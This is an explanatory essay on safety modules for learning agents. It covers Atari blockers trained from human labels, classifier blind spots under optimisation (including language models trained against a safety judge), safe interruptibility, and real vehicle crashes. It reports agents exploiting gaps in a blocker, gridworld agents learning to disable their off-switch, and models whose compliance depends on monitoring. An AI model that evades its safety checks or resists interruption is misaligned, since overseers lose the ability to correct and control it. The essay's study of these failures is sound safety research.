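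Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team picked one outcome in each game to forbid. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs away from a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level. The agent can avoid each of these outcomes at the last moment, so the person needs no skill at the game.

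### Pong: an agent that sought the catastrophe

Without a guard, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

The team then put the Pong blocker in front of other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter it. Even an agent that seeks out the harm can't cause it if the classifier has no gaps. Such a classifier was feasible in Pong because the danger depends on little more than the height of the paddle, and 120 examples of catastrophes were enough to train it.

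Another group of agents was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty outweighed any score the agent could earn, yet these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Once an agent avoids an action, it gets no new evidence that the action is bad, and its network gradually forgets. Even after mastering Pong, the agent with a blocker attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the team turned off both the agent's learning and its random choices, so the blocker has to stay on for as long as the agent is learning.

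### Road Runner: a death that paid

In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then repeats part of that level, where it already knows how to score. If it survives, it moves on to the second level, which takes a long time to master, and scores fewer points until then. A human player would accept this temporary loss, but a learning agent can get stuck repeating the first level.

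The blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the training run. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker failed to detect the danger, presumably because that part of the screen looks different from the rest. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker.

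The team went back to the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and trained it again:

| Guard | Average deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 |
| Failed blocker | 0.002 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The figure of 0.002 understates how badly the blocker failed, because it averages the deaths at the end with the long safe period before them. The corrected blocker was 50 times better than no guard, but at its rate an agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. The repair took little effort, but the team looked for labeling errors only after watching the agent die. With a physical robot, those deaths would have been the accidents that the scheme was meant to prevent.

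Some of the remaining deaths may have come from the way the blocker replaced actions. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again after each block, but it always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent had at least one option. If every action was dangerous, the blocker still allowed one of them.

### Selection without intent

Like the delivery robot in the corridor, the agent got past its safety module without planning to. It tried actions partly at random. When it approached death in a way the blocker recognised, it received a penalty, so it did that less often. When it died in a way the blocker missed, it received extra points and no penalty, so it did that more often. Over millions of frames, this process reinforces any way of dying that the blocker misses, as long as it earns extra points.

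The training record supports this explanation. Deaths had risen briefly several times before frame 16 million, so the blocker already had other gaps. But rewards were lower during those rises, and deaths became rare again. Deaths stayed high only after the agent found a gap that increased its reward.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. It argues that if designers forbid the option a search process ranks highest, the search will often settle on a very similar option just outside the ban. This happens only in settings too complicated for anyone to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role. Pong's forbidden zone is nearly as simple. In Road Runner, the bird can meet the coyote in many more places and ways, and the training frames covered only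 some of them.

### A hundred options with a 1 per cent error rate

A simple model shows how an accurate classifier can still leave a gap. Suppose an agent has $n$ harmful options, and the classifier misses each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it misses at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 100 options and a 1 per cent error rate, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of harmful options, but there is a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one.

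| Harmful options | Each missed with probability 1% | Each missed with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

To keep the chance of missing at least one of 100 options below 5 per cent, the classifier's chance of missing each one would have to be about 0.05 per cent or less.

The model is misleading in several ways. A classifier's errors are rarely independent, because it tends to misjudge similar situations together. Suppose the 100 options fall into ten groups of ten, and the classifier either recognises or misses a whole group. The chance of a gap then falls from 63 to 9.6 per cent, but any gap contains at least ten options, so the agent can find it more easily.

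The error rate also changes during training. A designer measures it on situations from the early stages, but as the agent improves, it reaches new situations where the error rate may be far higher than 1 per cent.

Finally, the formula gives the chance that a gap exists, not the chance that the agent will use it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates the two. In its experiment, a language model wrote up to 256 responses to each of 714 prompts. A safety classifier removed the responses it judged unsafe, and a reward model (a network that scores quality) picked the best of the rest. With one response per prompt, another classifier judged 9.1 per cent of the selected responses unsafe. With 256, the figure rose to 13.4 per cent with one reward model but fell to 6.8 per cent with another.

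The responses and the safety classifier were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how highly each reward model ranked the unsafe responses that the classifier missed. Wachi and colleagues also get 63 per cent for 100 tries, but they assume a case where each response has a 1 per cent chance of both passing the filter and outscoring every safe response. Road Runner resembled that case, because the deaths the blocker missed earned more than the safe play the agent had learned.

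### Why a person can't simply watch for longer

More examples would have helped the blocker, but collecting them takes a person's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames the person has to watch for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples. In Pong, $0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$ comes to about 4.4 hours.

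The ratio was only 166 because a new agent constantly tries catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6$ million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

This happened on a small scale in Space Invaders. After the person stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed at the far left of the screen and never went under the other two. The team estimated that waiting for examples under those barriers would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

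In a three-page version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) leave out Road Runner and report only the two successes. They estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of Space Invaders. But they also report that labelling 40,000 frames took 4 hours, and at that rate 5 million frames would take 500 hours.

In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders acknowledged that in many domains a person may never be able to hand over oversight completely. If some dangers appear only late in training, the person must either keep watching or come back whenever the agent reaches something new. The second option needs a detector for new situations, and according to the 2017 paper, this detector must also catch every new danger.

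### Training language models against a safety judge

Much of the evidence on optimisation against learned classifiers now comes from language models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability $p$ that a response is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was $1 - p$. They used a separate classifier to identify harmful responses and tracked those that Jev passed with high confidence.

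These missed harms became rarer in all 11 training runs, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven. In the main run, they fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of responses to harmful prompts. The harms that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so in most runs the missed harms made up a larger share of those that remained.

The result was worse when the team rounded the same judge's output to a reward of 0 or 1, with missed harms rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The models still did better on a standard test of harmful requests than before training, so a developer who relied on that test would have accepted them.

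The runs with the probability reward are encouraging, but the models had no separate task reward for answering harmful prompts, so a harmful answer that passed the judge earned no more than a safe one. In Road Runner, by contrast, the game's own reward gave the agent an incentive to die. The size of the blind spot is also uncertain. Two annotators checked a sample of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and the other classifier had flagged. They judged only 13.3 per cent to be harmful, and they often disagreed with each other.

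### Retraining, ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Retraining has helped, but with diminishing returns. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly trained a language model against a learned reward model, collected new judgements on the language model's outputs and retrained the reward model. A much larger reward model supplied these judgements in place of humans. The gap between the learned reward and the true one narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

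Retraining worked best when the team kept all data from earlier rounds and restarted from the original language model each time. A model that had already exploited the reward often failed to recover if they continued training it. This suggests that repairing a blocker may not be enough if the agent that found the gap stays in use. However, the experiment used small models and measured response quality.

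A newer version of a classifier can also keep the older version's blind spot. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of Jev on the same 267 harmful responses. The older one confidently passed 30 of them, and the newer one passed 29.

Ensembles, which combine several classifiers, help less than the simple model predicts because the classifiers' errors overlap. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. Requiring both to approve a response would therefore halve Jev's misses rather than cut them by 90%. Stronger models didn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of 10 harmful responses that people had identified and Jev had confidently passed.

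Averaging the verdicts of several judges can delay exploitation without preventing it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve maths problems using the average verdict of four language models as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but as training continued, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

Uncertainty estimates help when the classifier is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Jev's developers or users can send uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but confident mistakes never reach that judge. Raising the confidence required to pass a response from 93 to 99 per cent cut confident misses from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent of harmful responses, but increased the share of all responses sent for a second check from 19.4 to 63 per cent.

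Learned safety critics for robots have similar gaps. Some recent robot filters use a learned simulator to predict the results of actions, and treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) prevented both known and unseen kinds of failure in tests, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent all of them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead compares the simulator's predictions with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious when the errors are large.

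*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that a safety policy trained inside a learned simulator may exploit the simulator too, by choosing actions that it wrongly predicts to be safe. The policy then overestimates how safe it can keep the robot, even before a task policy finds ways past it. The paper's remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty during training, so that the policy prefers actions for which the simulator has enough data.

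## Which learning rules make an agent avoid being overridden

The Road Runner agent received a penalty whenever its blocker stopped it, so the blocks affected what it learned. With other learning rules, an agent learns the same policy it would have learned without overrides. The two kinds of rule may differ only in one term of the update formula, or in which action the software records after an override.

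### The warehouse robot and the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it goes outside, it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards stays indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes from outside.

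Engineers can fit a stop button to any agent, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that using it may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, so it should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

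They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The agent's behaviour is then

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is its own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it follows when interrupted, and $I(s)$ is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. It has to start below 1, because an agent that always stopped at the same place would never learn what lies beyond it.

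One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but slows learning about the situations in which people intervene.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, is not. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 0.9 points per step by staying where it is, or 1 point per step by visiting a second state, where an interruption may force it to take an action worth nothing. If interruptions are frequent enough, Sarsa learns to stay. A small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

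A weaker form of the property also provably holds for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to every kind of override. Their modified-action decision process adds one part to an ordinary decision process, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. For a shield that lets the agent choose only from permitted actions, it is

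$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is permitted,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Suppose the corridor robot's policy gives 0.6 to "continue", 0.3 to "pass slowly" and 0.1 to "stop". If the shield blocks "continue", $Z$ is 0.4, and the robot passes slowly with probability 0.75 and stops with probability 0.25.

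Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. It covers unwanted changes too, such as motors wearing out and no longer carrying out commands reliably.

Some learning rules create an adversarial state incentive, favouring policies that lead to states where overrides don't happen or reduce the agent's reward less. For example, the corridor robot might take a longer route through a wing where the sensor that detects people is broken.

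An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that the module won't override in the current state. If the shield replaces "continue" with "stop", the robot gains by proposing "pass slowly", which the shield allows. The engineers want this behaviour, despite the term "adversarial". In a worse case, training produces a policy that looks acceptable to a supervisor but isn't. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an agent with both incentives as trying to disable its off-switch and obscure its policy.

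To find out which incentives a learning rule has, Langlois and Everitt draw a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects. The override rule can affect the reward by changing which actions are executed and by changing which policy training produces. The diagram allows a policy incentive if these two paths meet at an action, before reaching any state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the diagram because the original could suggest that the agent observes each override before choosing. In the new version, the agent's choice depends only on the state.

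### One update formula, three choices of the next action

Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa keep a table of values and correct one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent executed, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the size of the correction. The three rules differ only in $a'$, the action they use to value the next state. A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, uses no such table.

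| Learning rule | Next action $a'$ | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The action with the highest value in $s'$ | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the agent executes in $s'$ | Yes | No |
| Direct reward maximisation | None | Yes | Yes |

Direct reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

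$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Bigr].$$

Evolution strategies make an agent avoid overrides that lower its total reward. They try variations of a policy and move towards those that get more reward, so a policy that avoids these overrides scores higher, however it avoids them. The proof takes one line, because the objective is the same quantity that the best policy for the process with overrides is defined to maximize.

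Q-learning settles on values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

The override rule $P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, so the equation is the same for a robot that nobody overrides. The equation has only one solution, so both robots learn the same values and policy.

Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, even if the supervisor then makes the agent take a different action. Its equation also leaves out $P_A$. By a standard theorem, a policy is optimal if it always takes the best action according to its own values, so virtual Sarsa also learns the best policy for a world without overrides. Orseau and Armstrong's repair of Sarsa works the same way.

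Empirical Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually executes in $s'$. For a fixed policy, its values are the true values of the overridden behaviour, so states where overrides reduce reward get low values. But when the agent chooses its current action, it compares the actions as if it could execute any of them. If it had learned that "continue" is worth 10 points in the corridor, it would keep proposing that action even if the shield always blocked it. It would also learn to avoid corridors where the shield makes it stop.

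The same convergence proof covers all three updates. The target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ is off by at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table, apart from random noise and a term that vanishes with time. The noise averages out as the corrections get smaller, so the largest error shrinks to zero.

For empirical Sarsa, this works only if consistent values exist. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which they don't. An override replaces action 3 with a bad action, but only when the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1. Action 3 is worth more than action 1's 2 points when that probability is below 1, but only −0.8 when it equals 1, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

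### The off-switch in numbers

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grids for testing safety problems, and Langlois and Everitt used two of them. In Off-Switch, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The short route passes through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent in half of the episodes. The agent then stays there, losing points, until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption.

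The code in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds* gives the returns for each route:

| | Short route | Route by the button |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 8 | 12 |
| Return without an interruption | 42 | 38 |
| Return with an interruption | −100 | Cannot happen |
| Average return | −29 | 38 |

An agent that takes interruptions into account gains 67 points on average by pressing the button. Pressing it would raise the agent's average score even if interruptions were rare. The two routes are equal when $42 - 142p = 38$, so any interruption probability $p$ above about 2.8 per cent is enough. For an agent that takes no account of interruptions, pressing the button is a detour that loses 4 points.

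The update formula produces this difference at the interruption cell, three moves from the start. From there, walking on to the goal is worth 45 points and standing still for the rest of the episode is worth −97. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the step into the cell at $-1 + 45 = 44$, because they assume that the agent will walk on. Empirical Sarsa averages over what the agent does next:

$$-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(45) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-97) = -27.$$

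These figures leave out the discount factor of 0.99 that the agents used, which makes them smaller but doesn't change which route is better.

### The same agents drink the whisky

In the second grid, Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin worth 50 points. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards the agent takes a random action 90 per cent of the time. The route around the flask takes six moves and returns 44. The straight route takes four moves and would return $50 + 5 - 4 = 51$ if the whisky did not affect the agent's moves. Drinking therefore gives a higher return only if the agent still reaches the coin in fewer than 11 moves on average.

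Langlois and Everitt changed both grids slightly. In Off-Switch, they added a cell that holds the interrupted agent, so that interruptions depend only on the current state. They shrank Whisky-Gold to four cells by two and biased the random moves away from the coin, since random moves do less damage on a small grid. They trained each algorithm at least ten times, for at least 10 million steps, and recorded whether the final policy was more likely to go towards the button or the whisky than away from it:

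| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm produced the right behavior in both grids. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa update their values as if the agent will always execute the action it chooses, so their agents leave the switch alone but also drink the whisky. The theory predicts all eight results, though some virtual Sarsa runs alternated between behaviors in Off-Switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. In a third task, where a supervisor relies on a simulation of the agent, the algorithms also differed as the theory predicts.

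Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, meaning it learns about the policy it follows, and it still leaves the switch alone. This rules out the explanation Leike and colleagues had suggested, that the difference lies between on-policy algorithms and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about a policy other than the one they follow.

### Which action the software records

Q-learning leaves the off-switch alone only if the software records the action the agent executed rather than the one it chose. The software stops an agent by changing its "left" into "up", which makes it bump into a wall. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and had to change their software to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that walking left often leaves it stuck, which would give it a reason to press the button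 that disables the off-switch.

Recording the proposed action makes the override part of the environment. Oh and colleagues define their filtered decision process this way, which lets them prove that a perfect filter need not reduce long-run performance. But Q-learning in the filtered process then finds the policy that earns the most reward with the filter in place, as direct reward maximisation would, so it gains both incentives. The relabelling in Recovery RL, which credits the outcome to the proposed action, has a similar effect.

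The incentive to avoid overrides does no harm if the filter is perfect and the agent can't change it, because the agent can then avoid them only by proposing safe actions. In other setups, the agent may also be able to avoid overrides by acting where a supervisor can't see it or by disabling a switch it can reach. Oh and colleagues assume a filter that never changes, which rules out a button like the one in Off-Switch.

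The same distinction applies to penalties for interventions. They reduced dependence on the filter in the drone experiments, but in Off-Switch a penalty would make interrupted episodes even worse for the agent and so give it more reason to press the button.

Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both grids right by having the software record the executed action after a supervisor's interruption and the proposed action after the agent drinks whisky. The agent would then take account of its own drunkenness but not of the supervisor's interruptions. The software must be able to tell the two kinds of override apart at every step. The method also works only if the override depends only on what the policy proposes in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who examines the policy as a whole.

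### How far the result reaches

The proofs assume that values are stored in a finite table and that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield violates the second assumption because the agent never executes a blocked action, so that action's value stays wherever the designer set it. If "continue" starts at 0, the corridor robot will prefer to pass slowly for 7 points, but if it starts at 20, the robot will propose it forever. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by letting some interruptions fail, which is acceptable when a person stops a robot from getting wet but not when the blocked action could kill someone.

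The modified Off-Switch grid doesn't seem to meet the condition either, since the supervisor overrides every action in the added cell. Q-learning behaved as predicted anyway, probably because the values in that cell don't affect which route it takes.

With neural networks, the evidence is thinner and the property is easier to lose. Rainbow normally uses three-step returns, which add up the rewards of three real steps before estimating the rest:

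$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \gamma^3 \max_{a} Q(s_{t+3}, a).$$

The second and third rewards depend on the actions the agent executed, so overrides affect the estimate. Leike and colleagues left these rewards out because an agent that uses them soon learns to avoid the whisky. Including them is meant to speed up learning, but it could teach an agent to avoid interruptions in the same way, which would give it a reason to disable its off-switch.

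Ignoring overrides has drawbacks even when everything works. Q-learning averages −29 points in Off-Switch, when it could average 38. The safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to carry it back each time. If a motor is damaged or a speed limiter is permanent, an agent that plans as if it had full control will choose routes it can't follow. Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem with scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down at two o'clock every night, its owner would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that ignores the shutdown can't learn to do that.

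An agent with neither incentive can still circumvent a safety module. Suppose a blocker catches nine dangerous shortcuts and misses a tenth. Q-learning doesn't give the tenth extra value for being unblocked, but the agent will still take it if its reward makes its estimated value the highest. The result therefore rules out a preference for avoiding the module, but it doesn't protect against the module's mistakes.

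### Policy-gradient training and large models

Developers mostly train large language models with policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when its outcome was better than expected. Langlois and Everitt's convergence results don't cover these methods, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible.

The existing small experiments are not reassuring. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, on the original Off-Switch grid, and it learned to press the button. This is expected because A2C learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and an interrupted episode returns −100.

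Langlois and Everitt tested a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override reversed the agent's preferences, so that an action became more likely to happen the less the policy favoured it:

| Algorithm | Policy's probabilities for the three actions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both Sarsas | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
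| Evolution strategy | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action so that the override would usually pick a better one. REINFORCE learned never to choose the worst action, and as a result the agent executed that action about 69 per cent of the time. It did worse than random choice, which would average 0. It neither ignored the override nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work. A policy-gradient agent may therefore respond to overrides in ways that fit neither of the two incentives.

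*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more broadly that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an incentive to change the enforcement process. Q-learning in Off-Switch is an exception, since the agent would gain an average of 67 points per episode by pressing the button but doesn't press it. But this depends on the learning rule, and developers of large models rarely use Q-learning. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make language models' compliance depend more on whether someone is monitoring them, even when the training doesn't reward scheming. That experiment varied monitoring, not overrides, so it is only indirect evidence that large models would learn to avoid being overridden.

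## Cars and aircraft with an independent safety system

In most of the experiments described so far, the safety module stayed on unless a researcher turned it off to test the effect. In real vehicles, engineers also delay or disable safety modules because the modules react to hazards that aren't there or interfere with another system. Engineers had done this to a vehicle involved in a fatal crash in 2018. In another crash, in 2023, the safety manoeuvre caused the harm. Neither crash involved a task policy that had learned to bypass its safety module.

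### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

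The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
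| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. As she walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects and did not predict that any of them would enter the lane.

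At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it found that this would no longer work.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but got no alert when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

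If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests what the car could have done instead. It had about 22 metres left when it recognised the emergency. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the results are:

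| Response at 1.2 seconds | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Braking at once, within Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash | 21 to 24 mph |
| Braking at 0.92 g, which police found the car could achieve | Stops after about 21 metres |

The last result leaves a margin of only about a metre, which a short delay in the brakes would eliminate. Within Uber's limits, the car could no longer avoid the collision, so the suppression did not cause it. But the suppression and the rule against braking only to soften a collision removed any chance of a much slower impact.

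The software had lost more time before that, in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising the danger. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking within half a second and avoided her.

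### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. This system switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, for two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems if both sent braking commands.

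Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at the top of the system's speed range for pedestrians, 43 mph. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a test track with the same model of car and a moving dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have at least reduced the harm.

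After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set which system has priority over the brakes in different circumstances. The factory system then stayed on while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching the factory system off before the crash without fully replacing it.

The factory braking was off and Uber's own braking was suppressed, so the operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also faulted Uber for relying on her. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and about five months earlier Uber had cut the crew of each car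 from two people to one.

### Why false alarms weaken a safety module

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and its detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 miles. The car then makes 100 unnecessary emergency stops for every one it needs.

Unnecessary stops can also be dangerous. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't attribute these rear-end collisions to false alarms, but they show why an engineer would hesitate to let a car brake hard without good reason.

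Engineers can respond by improving the detector, which may take years. They can also weaken the module, perhaps in an afternoon, by raising its threshold, adding a delay or turning it off. Because the ride gets smoother immediately and the lost protection shows only in the next real emergency, they can do this without ever deciding that safety matters less.

A one-second delay is a poor compromise at high speed. It filters out false alarms that clear up within that second, but at 44 mph the car travels about 20 metres in that time. After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about what would happen at 45 mph.

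### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

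Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The car carried out a safety response planned for a different kind of collision.

After an impact, the car had to select either an emergency stop, in which it stays where it is, or a less severe pullover response, in which it moves to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the collision detector worked out from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The detector classified the collision as a side impact, so the car selected the pullover response.

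The car was already in the outermost lane, so it shouldn't have needed the manoeuvre. But because the edge of the lane was mislabelled in the car's map, the software didn't classify the car's position as a place to stop.

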